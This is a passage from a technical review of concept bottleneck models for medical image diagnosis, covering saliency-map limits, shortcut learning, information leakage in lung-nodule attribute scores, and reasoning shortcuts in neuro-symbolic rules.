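Σᵢ L(g_a(xᵢ), cᵢₐ)

where cᵢₐ is the label for finding a in image i. Since cᵢₐ = cᵢᵦ for every image, writing the label for b instead would not change the sum. A detector that responds only to b therefore does as well as one that responds to a, and the network will tend to learn whichever is easier to see.

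The link does not have to be perfect. Raman and colleagues show that a detector can predict a concept without using its region if enough other concepts predict it. If s clues from other concepts each occur in at least a fraction β of images, and each is right at least 1 − α of the time, they bound the error at

α + (1 − β)ˢ

With ten clues, each 90% reliable and present in 30% of images, the bound is about 13%. The second term is the chance that an image contains no clue, assuming the clues occur independently. If they cluster in the same patients, more images would contain none.

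Findings often appear together because one disease can cause several of them. Heart failure can enlarge the heart (cardiomegaly) and also cause fluid to collect in and around the lungs, and the fluid can compress the lung next to it. A cardiomegaly detector could score well on most patients by detecting fluid at the base of the lungs. It would miss an enlarged heart in a patient with clear lungs, and would wrongly report one in a patient with a normal heart and fluid from an infection.

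Findings are useful for diagnosis because they share a cause, so developers can't simply choose unrelated ones. But they can train on more patients who have one finding without the other. Raman and colleagues found that training on more varied combinations of concepts made the scores depend less on the rest of the image.

Detectors that share pixels can also make a diagnosis overconfident. Suppose a noisy-OR model like XpertCausal includes a disease with a prior probability of 0.10 and two findings, each with a link probability of 0.70 and a leak probability of 0.05. One finding raises the probability of the disease to 0.61, and both raise it to 0.96. If the two detectors respond to the same patch of the image, the model will reach 0.96 on evidence that justifies only 0.61.

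### How far to trust a saliency map

Most of this evidence depends on saliency maps, and Margeloiu and colleagues themselves doubt that existing saliency methods suit concept bottleneck models. Different methods can give different results for the same detector. When Furby and colleagues applied another method to a detector for the king of hearts, it highlighted a different card.

The position of a highlighted patch can also mislead. Bai, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Classification* that a vision transformer could classify breast ultrasound images reliably while its highest-scoring patches lay outside the lesion. The highest-scoring patches of a ResNet-50, a convolutional network, tended to lie on the lesion. The transformer's scores measured how closely each patch's features resembled the features the transformer used for its diagnosis. But a transformer passes information between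 patches, so the features of a background patch can describe the lesion, and a high score there does not prove that the network used background pixels.

People also have to recognise what a map shows. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, point out that networks can tell a patient's sex or race from images in which clinicians can't reliably see either. Instead of relying on visual inspection, their method compares three networks: the one under test, one trained for the same diagnosis on balanced data, and one trained to predict sex. It divides the images into regions and, for each network, ranks the regions by average relevance. The tested network may be using sex as a shortcut if its ranking matches the sex-predicting network's more closely than the balanced network's ranking does. The method can find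 cues that nobody can see, but someone must first suspect that sex is the shortcut and have labels for it.

Even an accurate map shows only which part of the image a detector used, so it can't show whether the detector responded to the lung edge or to a chest drain lying across it. In *Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models for Trustworthy Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis*, Tonmoy, Che and colleagues (2026) warn that activity in the right zone doesn't replace checking that the concept itself is correct. The five of clubs is the closest experimental example, because its detector used the right card but the same cue was also used for two other cards.

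### Hiding the relevant anatomy

Masking an area and testing the network again avoids some of these problems. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues did this in *Mask of truth* (2024) with 93,203 images from PadChest, a public X-ray collection. They tested ordinary classifiers for five conditions, including cardiomegaly, but a concept detector for the same finding is essentially the same kind of network.

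Networks trained on full images performed better on images with the lungs removed than on images showing only the lungs, for all five conditions. This is partly expected for cardiomegaly, because removing the exact shape of the lungs leaves the heart visible. It is more worrying for pneumonia and atelectasis, which are lung conditions.

The researchers also covered the lungs with a rectangle, which hid the heart too. Networks trained and tested on these images still had an AUROC of at least 0.74 for every condition. A model that used only the patient's birth year and sex and the direction of the X-ray beam scored between 0.60 and 0.77. The networks did better than this model on every condition, so the remaining borders of the X-ray must contain clues beyond those three. As with the covered skin lesions, this doesn't show how much a network relies on such clues when it is given the whole image.

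Results were different for photographs of the retina. Doctors diagnose glaucoma from the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. On Chákṣu, a set of 1,345 photographs, networks trained and tested with the disc removed had an AUROC of 0.58, which fell to 0.44 when a rectangle hid the disc's shape as well. With only the disc visible, the AUROC was 0.78, compared with 0.68 for full images, so cropping to the relevant anatomy can improve a model when the disease is confined to one small structure.

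### Training with region masks

If experts have outlined the relevant region, developers can use the outlines in training. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, compared several ways of doing this and tested them with confounders. In their own method, ActDiff, the network processes each image twice, once intact and once with the pixels outside the outline shuffled. Training then minimises

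L_clf + λ‖o(x_masked) − o(x)‖₂

L_clf is the usual classification error, and o(x) is the list of features the network computes from image x. The second term penalises differences between the features of the shuffled and intact images. Two of the other methods penalise a network directly when its saliency map shows relevance outside the outline.

The first test, a reversed-confounder test, used artificial images. The network had to tell images with one cross from images with two. In the training images, a small box in one of the bottom corners also indicated the correct class, but in the test images the boxes swapped corners. An ordinary network relied on the box and had an AUROC of about 0. A network trained with ActDiff learned to use the crosses, as did one trained only on shuffled images. The two methods that penalised saliency also stopped the network from relying on the box, but their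 training was unstable and they never reached the best performance.

The network trained on shuffled images is a problem for anyone who relies on saliency maps. Its maps highlighted the box, even though it had no chance to learn that the box mattered and it performed well when the box was misleading.

Viviano and colleagues then built two tests from real medical images, in which a disease was correlated with the hospital or with the view of the X-ray, and changed the correlation between training and testing. The methods that used outlines performed better than ordinary training on these tests. But networks whose saliency maps matched the experts' outlines more closely did not reliably perform better. The researchers conclude that the cause of poor performance may not always be confined to a particular part of the image. A hospital's image style, for instance, is present both inside and outside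 the outline of the lungs.

### Bottleneck models with a region for each finding

Tonmoy and colleagues apply the same idea to each concept separately. Their breast ultrasound model has 16 concepts from the BI-RADS descriptions of breast lesions. For each concept, a network produces a coarse map of 14 × 14 cells. The concept score is the average of the highest quarter of the cells, and a linear layer makes the diagnosis from the 16 scores alone.

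An expert's outline of the lesion defines two zones. Concepts such as shape and margin belong to the lesion itself, slightly enlarged. Shadowing and enhancement, which are dark or bright areas behind a lesion, belong to a band just below it. Training adds two penalties for each concept:

max(0, 0.1 − (μ_in − μ_out))

1 − (activity inside the zone / total activity)

μ_in and μ_out are the average activity inside and outside the zone. The first penalty disappears once the average inside is higher by 0.1, while the second keeps pushing activity into the zone. The model needs the outlines only for training.

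The experiments used BrEaST, a public collection that contains 256 images according to Harmanani and colleagues. Tonmoy and colleagues also shrank the training outlines to see how much outline quality mattered. For concepts that belong in a lesion zone, the last column gives the share of activity inside the correct zone.

| Model | Diagnosis, AUROC | Concepts, AUROC | Activity in lesion zone |
|---|---|---|---|
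| Image-only network | 0.874 | – | – |
| Ordinary bottleneck | 0.869 | 0.741 | 15% |
| Bottleneck with zones | 0.892 | 0.771 | 82% |
| Zones from slightly shrunken outlines | 0.853 | 0.768 | 88% |
| Zones from heavily shrunken outlines | 0.856 | 0.751 | 84% |

The large increase in activity inside the zone shows that the penalties worked as designed. The gain in diagnosis is much less certain, because it was 0.023 over the ordinary bottleneck, whose results had a standard deviation of 0.040 across the five test rounds. Slightly shrinking the outlines put even more activity in the correct zone, but diagnosis became worse than with no zones. As in Viviano and colleagues' experiments, better localisation did not reliably mean better performance.

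The zones also restrict the model less than the maps suggest. The highest quarter of the map is 49 cells, so if a lesion covers only 25, nearly half the cells in the average must come from outside it. Each cell also summarises a much larger part of the image than the square it occupies, so activity in the right cell may depend on pixels elsewhere. Preventing this would require a design that keeps those pixels from affecting the score. Ultrasound operators often place measuring marks at the edge of a lesion, and the enlarged zone would include them. Tonmoy and colleagues did not test the model with a confounder or on images from several hospitals, though they list multi-centre studies as future work.

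*Towards Fine-Grained and Verifiable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests GenCBM, a model that needs no outlines, on skin images and CheXpert. GenCBM predicts concepts from the internal code of an image generator. It can also change that code to raise or lower a concept's score, generate the new image and mark the pixels that changed. A doctor can then see what the model associates with the concept, as well as where. If raising the "cardiomegaly" score made a pacemaker appear, for example, the doctor would see that the model was using the wrong feature.

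A large change to the code can also alter features that merely accompany the concept. Fang and colleagues therefore try changes of many sizes and keep only the areas that change consistently. This gives a sharper map but may remove evidence that a detector has confused two findings that occur together.

GenCBM's average F1 for predicting concepts was 63% on skin images and 39% on CheXpert, where an ordinary bottleneck model also scored 39%. Fang and colleagues judged the maps from example images. They did not measure the maps' overlap with experts' outlines or test the model with a confounder.

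*A Concept-informed Interpretable Artificial Intelligence Framework for Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis* (2026) reports similar evidence for another breast ultrasound model, IBUS. The model's saliency maps overlapped better with the lesions when it used BI-RADS descriptions. Without them, it often responded to irrelevant structures even when its diagnosis was correct.

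## Lung-nodule ratings that carry more information than their names say

Even a concept detector that uses the right part of the image can produce a score containing information beyond whether the named finding is present. Researchers call this extra information *leakage*, and the diagnosis layer can use it.

Lung nodules are well suited to studying leakage because radiologists have rated thousands of them. A nodule is a small, roundish spot on a CT scan of the lungs. Most are harmless, but some are early cancers. LIDC-IDRI, a public collection of scans from 1,010 patients at seven US centres, includes ratings from up to four chest radiologists for each nodule at least 3 mm across. *Distilling CT Foundation Models into Editable Concept Bottlenecks* (Tushar, Adamo and Rubin, 2026) lists the eight attributes the radiologists rated: subtlety (how clearly the nodule stands out), internal structure,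 calcification, sphericity, margin (how sharp the border is), lobulation (a scalloped outline), spiculation (spikes at the edge) and texture. Doctors rely mainly on subtlety, lobulation, spiculation and texture to judge whether a nodule is malignant.

### One finding at two hospitals

Suppose that a detector gives clearly spiculated nodules a score of 0.90 at hospital A and 0.80 at hospital B, because A's scanner produces sharper edges. Both scores mean "present". Suppose also that 60% of the spiculated nodules at A are malignant, compared with 20% at B, because A receives more patients with suspected cancer. A diagnosis layer that trains on both hospitals' patients can fit these rates with the formula

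P(malignant) = σ(17.9c − 15.7)

where c is the spiculation score and σ converts the result into a probability. A score of 0.90 gives 60% and a score of 0.80 gives 20%. The model has no concept called "hospital", but its diagnosis now depends on the hospital.

The formula fails when the setting changes. At a third hospital with a sharp scanner and few cancer patients, it would predict a 60% cancer risk for every spiculated nodule. It also fails when a radiologist corrects a rating. If a radiologist at B changes 0.80 to 1 to confirm that the spikes are there, the predicted risk jumps from 20% to 90%, which is higher than the true rate at either hospital.

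Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 removes this leak. Both hospitals' nodules then get a 1, so the diagnosis layer has to give them the same risk, which would be 40% if the two groups were equally large. Rounding also discards the difference between a faintly and a heavily spiculated nodule, which may matter for the diagnosis.

Even after rounding, several scores together can reveal which hospital a scan came from. If the lobulation detector gives borderline nodules 0.55 at hospital A and 0.45 at hospital B, rounding turns these scores into 1 and 0. The pattern "spiculated and lobulated" then becomes more common at A, and "spiculated but not lobulated" more common at B. Eight rounded attributes allow 256 patterns, and the diagnosis layer can use any that are more common at one hospital. This example shows that a leak is possible, but not how often it happens.

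Independent training, which Koh and colleagues tried on knee X-rays, protects in a different way. The diagnosis layer never trains on the detector's scores, so it can't adapt to the gap between 0.80 and 0.90. The two hospitals would still get slightly different predictions, but training wouldn't magnify the difference.

### Measuring the surplus

In 2021, Mahinpei and colleagues gave one of the first demonstrations that a diagnosis layer can use concept scores to recover information about other concepts or the diagnosis itself when those scores are probabilities or other continuous values (as recounted in Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026, *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*). Margeloiu and colleagues' jointly trained single-finding knee models, from the same year, also leaked information about the diagnosis.

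In 2025, two groups, Makonnen and colleagues and Parisini and colleagues, proposed measures based on mutual information. I(A; B) is the amount, in bits, by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Let Cᵢ be the true label for concept i, Ĉᵢ the model's score for it and Y the diagnosis. A model has *task leakage* if

I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y)

and *inter-concept leakage* if, for some other concept j,

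I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ)

In the two-hospital example, every spiculated nodule has the true label "present", so the label gives no information about which of these nodules are malignant. If equal numbers of them come from each hospital, the score gives 0.12 of the 0.97 bits needed to determine the diagnosis.

The right-hand sides matter because real findings occur together. A lobulation score that predicts spiculation isn't leaking if the radiologists' lobulation ratings predict it equally well. But the inequalities compare totals, so they can miss a leak in a poor detector. If a score loses some information about the real finding and gains as much about the hospital, the two sides can be equal. Researchers also have to estimate these quantities, because the scores are continuous and often have many dimensions.

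An older measure, the Oracle Impurity Score, uses small prediction networks instead. For each pair of concepts, one network tries to predict concept k from the model's internal features for concept j, and its AUROC goes into a table M. A second table, M°, holds the AUROCs of networks that use the true labels instead of the features. For J concepts, the score is

OIS = (2/J) · ‖M − M°‖

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the summed squared differences. Parveen and Zia (2026), in *Certified, Not Explained*, computed it for five sets of models that had learned six of the LIDC-IDRI attributes. Between 54% and 60% of the squared score came from the diagonal of the table, which records how well the features for each concept predict that same concept. The measure was therefore mostly picking up weak detectors, not leakage.

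They then looked only at the other cells, and subtracted the average in M° from the average in M. For their final model the difference was 0.005 (95% confidence interval −0.012 to 0.021). As far as this test could detect, the features for one attribute therefore revealed no more about the others than the radiologists' own ratings did. The test covers only leakage between the six attributes, so a model could pass it even if its scores revealed which hospital a scan came from.

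### Concepts named with random words

If leakage is large enough, the names of the concepts hardly matter. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) ran a comparison with meaningless concepts, which the KnoBo experiments did not include. They used other bottleneck models and photographs of 200 bird species. They replaced each concept with "bird" followed by a random word, such as "bird pizza", and had software label which photographs showed it.

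The existing method VLG-CBM assigns each concept to certain species and searches for it only in photographs of those species. With random words as concepts, it came close to the 76.7% accuracy of an ordinary network while using only one or two concepts per prediction. A concept that can be marked present only in photographs of one species is practically another label for that species. When De Santis and colleagues had the software search for every concept in every photograph, accuracy fell substantially, but models with random words still did much better than chance.

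Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, explain one reason. Many recent models compute every concept score as a weighted sum of image features h, then compute the diagnosis as a weighted sum of the scores:

ŷ = W_f(W_c h) = (W_f W_c)h = Wh

Two weighted sums applied in sequence are equivalent to one. If there are at least as many concepts as image features, and the concept weights W_c preserve all the information in h, then training can choose W_f to reproduce any linear classifier on the features, whatever the concepts are called. Linear models of this kind exceeded 85% accuracy on 100 classes of everyday objects, both when their concepts were random strings of letters and when they were terms from Roman law. De Santis and colleagues cite evidence that roughly half as many concepts as features can be enough.

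One remedy is to limit how many concepts contribute to each prediction. De Santis and colleagues define a concept's contribution as the absolute value of its score times its weight, and count the fewest concepts whose contributions make up 95% of the total. Their model, M-CBM, finds patterns in a trained network's internal features and uses GPT-4.1 to name them. When this count was about three to five, M-CBM was more accurate with real names than with random words. At ten or more, the advantage largely disappeared.

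Tapli and colleagues instead add a nonlinear step between the image features and the concept scores, so the two sums can't merge into one. This makes accuracy depend on the choice of concepts, but it doesn't ensure that each score measures the concept it is named after. Koh and colleagues' knee models had deep, nonlinear detectors, and the concept scores in the jointly trained ones still carried extra information.

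A model with eight nodule attributes has far fewer concepts than image features, so it can't reproduce an arbitrary classifier in this way. But it only has to choose between benign and malignant, rather than among 200 species, so a single score that tracks malignancy for the wrong reason could influence the diagnosis.

### What eight attributes add to the size of a nodule

Tushar and colleagues built their bottleneck on two *foundation models*, networks that other researchers had trained on large numbers of CT scans for general use. CT-FM learned from whole scans, and FMCIB learned from nodules. The team left both networks unchanged and fitted a linear formula for each attribute to the LIDC-IDRI ratings of 2,610 nodules. They trained another model to predict malignancy from the eight attribute scores and the nodule's measured size, using 5,302 nodules from LUNA25, a collection from a national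 screening trial. They tested this model on 581 other LUNA25 nodules and 2,487 nodules from Duke University.

| Inputs to the malignancy prediction | LUNA25, AUROC | Duke, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Nodule size alone | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| CT-FM attributes and size | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| FMCIB attributes and size | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| CT-FM features, without size | below 0.86 | 0.60 |
| FMCIB features, without size | below 0.86 | 0.67 |

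Adding the attributes to nodule size did not measurably improve the scores. The models that used raw features scored lower, but they didn't receive the nodule's size, so this doesn't show that naming the attributes helped. Tushar and colleagues plan to test the raw features together with size. They don't report a result for the attributes alone, so the attributes may contain useful information that size already provides.

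The team says the concept models maintained their performance on the external patients, but AUROC fell by 0.13 to 0.14. The attribute scores are unlikely to be the cause, since the AUROC for size alone fell by the same amount. The Duke nodules may be harder to classify by size.

On nodules that Tushar and colleagues held back from fitting, the attribute scores matched the radiologists' ratings poorly. The FMCIB formulas explained 24% of the variation in subtlety ratings, 17% in spiculation and texture, and 15% in lobulation. The CT-FM formulas explained 5% to 11%. Both explained almost none of the variation in calcification, sphericity or internal structure. On the nodules used for fitting, the FMCIB formulas appeared to explain 98% of the variation, because they had 4,096 features to combine and only 2,610 nodules to match.

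The study did not measure leakage, so it is unknown what else the scores contain. They might partly reflect nodule size. Large nodules stand out more, so a formula could predict subtlety fairly well from size, and its score would then repeat information that the malignancy model already has. Correlating each attribute score with size would be a simple check.

The model is easy to edit because it adds up a separate contribution from each input. Raising the lobulation score from a low value to a high one increased the predicted risk by an average of 0.04 with CT-FM and 0.07 with FMCIB. For spiculation, the increase was 0.03 with both. A radiologist would expect these increases, but knowing how the formula responds to a score is of limited use to a doctor if that score explains at most 17% of what radiologists mean by its name.

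### Heart volumes with no physical scale

A concept can also carry less information than its name suggests. Han and Kim (2026), in *Loss Invariance Determines What Concept Layers Encode*, show this with ultrasound videos of the heart. Doctors use these to estimate the ejection fraction, the share of blood that the left ventricle pumps out with each beat:

EF = 100 · (V_ED − V_ES) / V_ED

V_ED is the ventricle's volume when full, and V_ES is its volume after it contracts. These two volumes were the model's only concepts, and it calculated the ejection fraction from them with this formula, so it had no side channel and no missing concept.

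When Han and Kim trained the model only to match the ejection fraction, it predicted full volumes between 1.6 and 2.0 millilitres for all 1,276 test patients. The real average was 91.6 millilitres. The ejection fraction is a ratio, so multiplying both volumes by the same number leaves it unchanged, and training on it alone did not favour the real volumes. For example, volumes of 120 and 60 millilitres give an ejection fraction of 50%, and so do volumes of 2 and 1.

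The model looked fine when judged only by the ejection fraction. Its average error was 6.9 percentage points, against 7.1 for a network that predicted the ejection fraction directly. Neither result is strong, since always predicting the same value gave an error of 9.1 and an established video network reached 4.8. Checking the ratio of the two volumes would not have exposed the problem either. Han and Kim penalised errors in that ratio in an earlier design, then realised that the penalty was mathematically identical to the one for errors in the ejection fraction.

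The remedy was to train on the volumes in millilitres as well. This reduced the average error in the full volume from 89.8 to 25.8 millilitres, but raised the error in the ejection fraction to 7.3 points. The predicted volumes still varied only about half as much as the real ones.

Such a model would also respond badly to a doctor's corrections. Suppose it predicts volumes of 2 and 1 millilitres for a patient whose true volumes are 120 and 60. If the doctor corrects only the full volume, the ejection fraction changes from a correct 50% to 99%. It returns to 50% only if the doctor corrects both volumes.

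### Erasing part of the image exactly

Training penalties can make a detector rely more on the nodule, but they don't prevent distant pixels from affecting its score. Parveen and Zia designed a nodule model that discards parts of the image, so those parts can't affect its score.

The model takes one slice of a CT scan, cropped around the nodule, and divides it into 64 square patches. It calculates a *gate* between 0 and 1 for each patch and discards any patch whose gate is exactly 0. On new images, it discarded about two-thirds of the patches. The rest of the network, a type called Mamba, processes the remaining patches in sequence and keeps a running summary. It uses this summary to predict six of the eight nodule attributes (all but calcification and internal structure), and a logistic regression then predicts malignancy from those six scores alone.

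In Mamba, a number called the step size controls how much each patch changes the running summary. Researchers often treat it as a map of what the network used, on the assumption that a patch with a step size of 0 has no effect. Parveen and Zia show that this is wrong, because the network mixes each patch with its neighbours before it updates the summary. The guarantee needs two other conditions. The network must multiply each patch by its gate before the mixing:

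cᵤ = gᵤ · aᵤ

where aᵤ holds the values for patch u and gᵤ is its gate. It must also leave discarded patches out of the weighted average that it uses to score each attribute. With the gates held fixed, nothing in a discarded patch can then affect an attribute score or the diagnosis.

The pair tested this on 15 trained models by filling the discarded patches with extreme noise. When both conditions held, the outputs did not change at all, even when the gates no longer controlled the step size. When the pair removed the gates from the mixing step, the outputs before conversion to probabilities changed by up to 5.4.

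The gated model's AUROC was 0.843, the same as for a Mamba bottleneck without gates. A bottleneck built on a vision transformer reached 0.873, and a convolutional network without a bottleneck reached 0.908. The gated model used radiologists' outlines of the nodule for half of its training patients. Without them, its AUROC was 0.804.

These figures measure agreement with radiologists, not the detection of confirmed cancer. A nodule counted as malignant if the radiologists' average suspicion rating was above 3, and Parveen and Zia left out nodules with ratings close to 3. The same radiologists also rated the attributes, so the attributes probably predict these labels better than they would predict biopsy results. The study used 764 nodules from one collection and had no external test.

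The guarantee holds only for a given set of gates, which the model calculates from the image. In an earlier version, replacing the discarded patches with air and recalculating the gates reopened all the gates and changed the attribute scores. The discarded areas may therefore still matter, because different image content there could have led the model to keep them.

The guarantee also doesn't show that the remaining evidence is clinically right. Parveen and Zia retrained the model with the attribute and malignancy labels shuffled among nodules, but kept the correct outlines. Its diagnoses were then no better than chance (AUROC 0.48), yet it kept almost the same patches as before. Its gate maps had a correlation of 0.993 with the original model's, compared with 0.992 between two normally trained models. The gates therefore show where the model learned from the outlines to locate the nodule,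 but they don't explain why it classifies a nodule as malignant.

The patches that the model keeps contain useful evidence. In another experiment, the pair shifted the crops to move the nodule off centre, then removed the 16 patches with the highest gates and trained a new network on what was left. Its AUROC was 0.67, compared with 0.82 when they removed 16 patches at random. But useful evidence can include a shortcut. In the two-hospital example, the scanner changes the sharpness of the nodule's own edge, so the cue lies in patches that the model should keep, and exact erasure would not remove it.

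### The case for allowing some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that leakage, treated so far as a fault, is partly necessary when a model's list of concepts is incomplete, because few people would accept a strict bottleneck's lower accuracy to gain interpretability.

The nodule results partly fit this argument. Adding a bottleneck reduced the convolutional network's AUROC from 0.908 to 0.845. When Parveen and Zia replaced all six predicted attributes in their gated model with the radiologists' ratings, AUROC was 0.890, still below the unrestricted network's 0.908. The unrestricted network may have used calcification, size or something that nobody rated, or it may have used a shortcut.

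Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage *benign* if it meets two conditions. The first, sufficiency, is that the unnamed part of the model, R, supplies whatever the image X reveals about the diagnosis Y beyond the true concepts C:

I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

The second, localisation, is that information about each named concept stays in the part of the model that a user changes to correct that concept. He encourages both by adding a training term that measures the error in the diagnosis when every concept is set to its true value.

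He tested this on the bird photographs with only 22 concepts. A strict bottleneck with independent training identified 47.6% of the birds correctly. A model with 500 extra unnamed values and the new training term identified 73.3%, and predicted the named concepts almost as well as the strict bottleneck did. Its accuracy also improved when users supplied the true concepts. On average, 4.3 of the five largest weights for each species matched those of the strict bottleneck, compared with 2.0 without the new term.

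The similarity between the largest weights is only partly reassuring, because 500 small weights can together have a large effect. Accuracy rose by 26 points, which suggests that they did. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such a model explains its predictions only in part, but argues that a strict bottleneck with the same concepts explains no more and is less accurate.

Shortcuts are the harder problem for Espinosa Zarlenga's argument. Sufficiency requires the unnamed values to preserve everything in the image that helps predict the label in the training data, including signs of which hospital the image came from if those help predict cancer. Leakage that meets both of his conditions could therefore still be dangerous in a diagnostic model. He calls the concern about shortcuts legitimate, but regards it as a general problem with neural networks and does not try to answer it.

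He also co-wrote *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026), which proves that meeting both conditions does not guarantee that correcting a concept will help. In the cases it constructs, localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as one likes, but replacing a wrong concept score with the right one makes the error arbitrarily large. The diagnosis layer can learn to combine a mistaken concept score with unnamed values that compensate for the mistake. Correcting the score alone leaves the compensation in place, much as correcting one heart volume leaves the other at the wrong scale.

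Radiologists would rarely check every concept, so it matters what happens when only some are corrected. Verghese and colleagues tested this by training models on bird photographs with 50 concepts and correcting the concepts one at a time in random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's training term, correcting all 50 reduced the error slightly on average. But in 91% of the orders, the error was at some point higher than before any corrections, though usually only by a small amount. Such orders were more common in models whose concepts explained less of the task.

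Their remedy is another training penalty. Let ℓ_S be the error after correcting a set of concepts S, and i one more concept to correct. The penalty is the average of

max(0, ℓ_{S∪{i}} − ℓ_S)

over randomly chosen sets, so it applies only when a correction makes the diagnosis worse. With both terms, the share of sequences with a harmful point fell from 91% to 51%, and the largest increase in error along a sequence fell by 93% on average. Accuracy stayed at about 78%.

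Parveen and Zia found a similar irregularity with nodules. Replacing the predicted attributes with the radiologists' ratings one at a time raised AUROC to 0.893 after five attributes, but it fell to 0.890 after the sixth. Only seven of the 15 models improved or stayed the same after every correction. For one fifth of the data, the predicted attributes gave better results than the radiologists' ratings in all three training runs. Either leakage or unusual ratings in that fifth could explain this, but Parveen and Zia could not tell which.

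Neither paper on benign leakage bases its main experiments on medical images. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) reviewed 123 papers on concept bottleneck models. Of these, 72 used the same bird collection, seven used CheXpert and six used the knee X-rays. They also point out that nobody knows whether the concept lists for the usual datasets are complete. Without knowing that, a developer can't tell how much of a leaky model's extra accuracy comes from real findings missing from the list.

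## Rules satisfied by the wrong findings

A model that learns only from diagnoses and a written rule can satisfy the rule and get every diagnosis right while its "haemorrhage" score responds to exudates. Researchers call this a *reasoning shortcut*. It differs from leakage, where a concept score can still be right about the finding it names. Unlike the shortcuts described so far, it doesn't require a confounder, and it can arise even if the rule is correct, the labels contain no errors and the supply of images is unlimited.

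This problem can arise in neuro-symbolic models trained with few or no labels for their findings. Developers often train them this way because experts' time is expensive and the rule seems to supply the information that labels would.

### A referral rule with 27 solutions

Suppose a clinic has thousands of retinal photographs with correct referral decisions, but nobody has marked the lesions. A developer builds in the rule "refer if haemorrhage or exudate" and trains a network to supply the two findings. If h and e are the network's probabilities for haemorrhage and exudate, and the model treats them as independent, then

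P(refer) = 1 − (1 − h)(1 − e)

For a patient with a haemorrhage and no exudate, accurate detectors might give h = 0.99 for haemorrhage and e = 0.01 for exudate, so the probability of referral is 0.99. If each detector had instead learned to detect the other's finding, they would give h = 0.01 and e = 0.99, and the probability would be the same. Training compares only this probability with the recorded decision, so it does not favour the accurate detectors over the swapped ones.

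We can count the solutions if we assume that all four combinations of findings occur and that the network always translates a given true combination into the same predicted one. A reading is a complete set of these translations. Each of the four combinations can be translated in four ways, so there are 4⁴ = 256 readings. A reading that gets every referral right must translate "neither" as "neither", or the model would refer healthy patients. It can translate each of the other three combinations as any of those three, because all of them lead to referral. That leaves 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 readings, only one of which is intended. The table shows three of the 27.

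| True findings | Correct decision | Intended reading | Names exchanged | Every lesion called exudate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Don't refer | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| Haemorrhage only | Refer | Haemorrhage only | Exudate only | Exudate only |
| Exudate only | Refer | Exudate only | Haemorrhage only | Exudate only |
| Both | Refer | Both | Both | Exudate only |

The general formula comes from Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*:

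number of shortcuts = Σ_α 1[β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data] − 1

Here α is a reading, g a true combination of findings and β the rule. The bracket equals 1 if the reading gives the right decision for every combination, and the final −1 excludes the intended reading. If all combinations occur and M of them lead to the same decision, those M contribute a factor of M^M, so the total grows quickly. If the rule listed three kinds of lesion instead of two, seven combinations would lead to referral, and 7⁷ = 823,543 readings would get every decision right.

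Now suppose experts label haemorrhages in every photograph, but not exudates. The model must translate "exudate only" correctly, because it has to report no haemorrhage and still refer the patient. It can report an exudate or not for each of the two combinations that include a haemorrhage, which leaves 2 × 2 = 4 readings. The model can still be wrong about exudates, but only in patients who also have a haemorrhage.

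Separate detectors reduce the number of possible readings further, to just the intended one, if each receives only the evidence for its own finding. This works even with no labelled lesions. The haemorrhage detector's output can then depend only on whether there is a haemorrhage, and the exudate detector's only on whether there is an exudate. Both must output "absent" when their lesion is absent, or the model would refer healthy patients. Each must also output "present" for a patient who has only its lesion, because the other detector can't trigger the referral.

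This works only if some patients have one lesion without the other. If haemorrhages and exudates always occurred together, three combinations of detector outputs would fit the diagnosis, and in two of them one detector would never respond. It is also hard to keep the detectors separate when they work from a photograph. Two networks that both receive the whole image aren't separate, because either can respond to either lesion. Giving each network only its own evidence would require knowing where the lesions are, and the clinic doesn't have that information.

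The count is not a probability, because training doesn't choose among the 27 readings at random and might find the intended one. The count also leaves out readings based on anything other than the two lesions. For instance, a network could tie "haemorrhage" to laser scars if only referred patients had them.

### When diagnoses are enough to identify the findings

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026), an introduction to the subject, sets out when a model can learn the intended findings from diagnoses alone. The analysis assumes that each image shows one definite combination of findings, which determines the diagnosis. If the number of shortcuts is then zero, any model that perfectly fits an unlimited supply of labels must have learned the intended findings. The result also requires that a model can't become fully certain of a diagnosis by dividing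 its belief between combinations that lead to different diagnoses. Standard probabilistic logic meets this condition.

Medical rules usually give several combinations of findings the same diagnosis. If nothing restricts the detector, it can then fit the diagnoses in more than one way, however many images there are. For example, the 11 findings in Rafferty and colleagues' chest X-ray model allow 2,048 combinations for only six labels. That model avoids the problem because its findings are labelled too.

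Restricting the detector can help, as in the referral example. Marconato and colleagues describe a related result for a single detector that reads the k separate objects in an image, such as handwritten digits, one at a time. Under a further condition on the rule, the concept error shrinks at least as fast as the k-th root of the label error, up to a constant. With two digits, a label error of 1% could still accompany a concept error of around 10%.

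All 27 readings lead to exactly the same referrals, so correct referrals can't reveal the error. Testing on held-back images won't distinguish the readings, and neither will a reversed-confounder test that scores only the diagnosis. Checking the rule doesn't help either, because a formal proof that the system always refers when it reports an exudate would be valid for every reading, including those in which "exudate" means haemorrhage.

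The error matters when someone uses the findings. A doctor who looks for the reported exudate and finds none might overrule a correct referral. The error could also matter if a hospital reuses the detectors with another rule. Marconato and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that must stop for pedestrians or red lights and has learned to confuse the two. If engineers reuse its detectors in an ambulance that may pass red lights in an emergency, the ambulance will mistake pedestrians for red lights and drive on.

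### Checking a rule set before training

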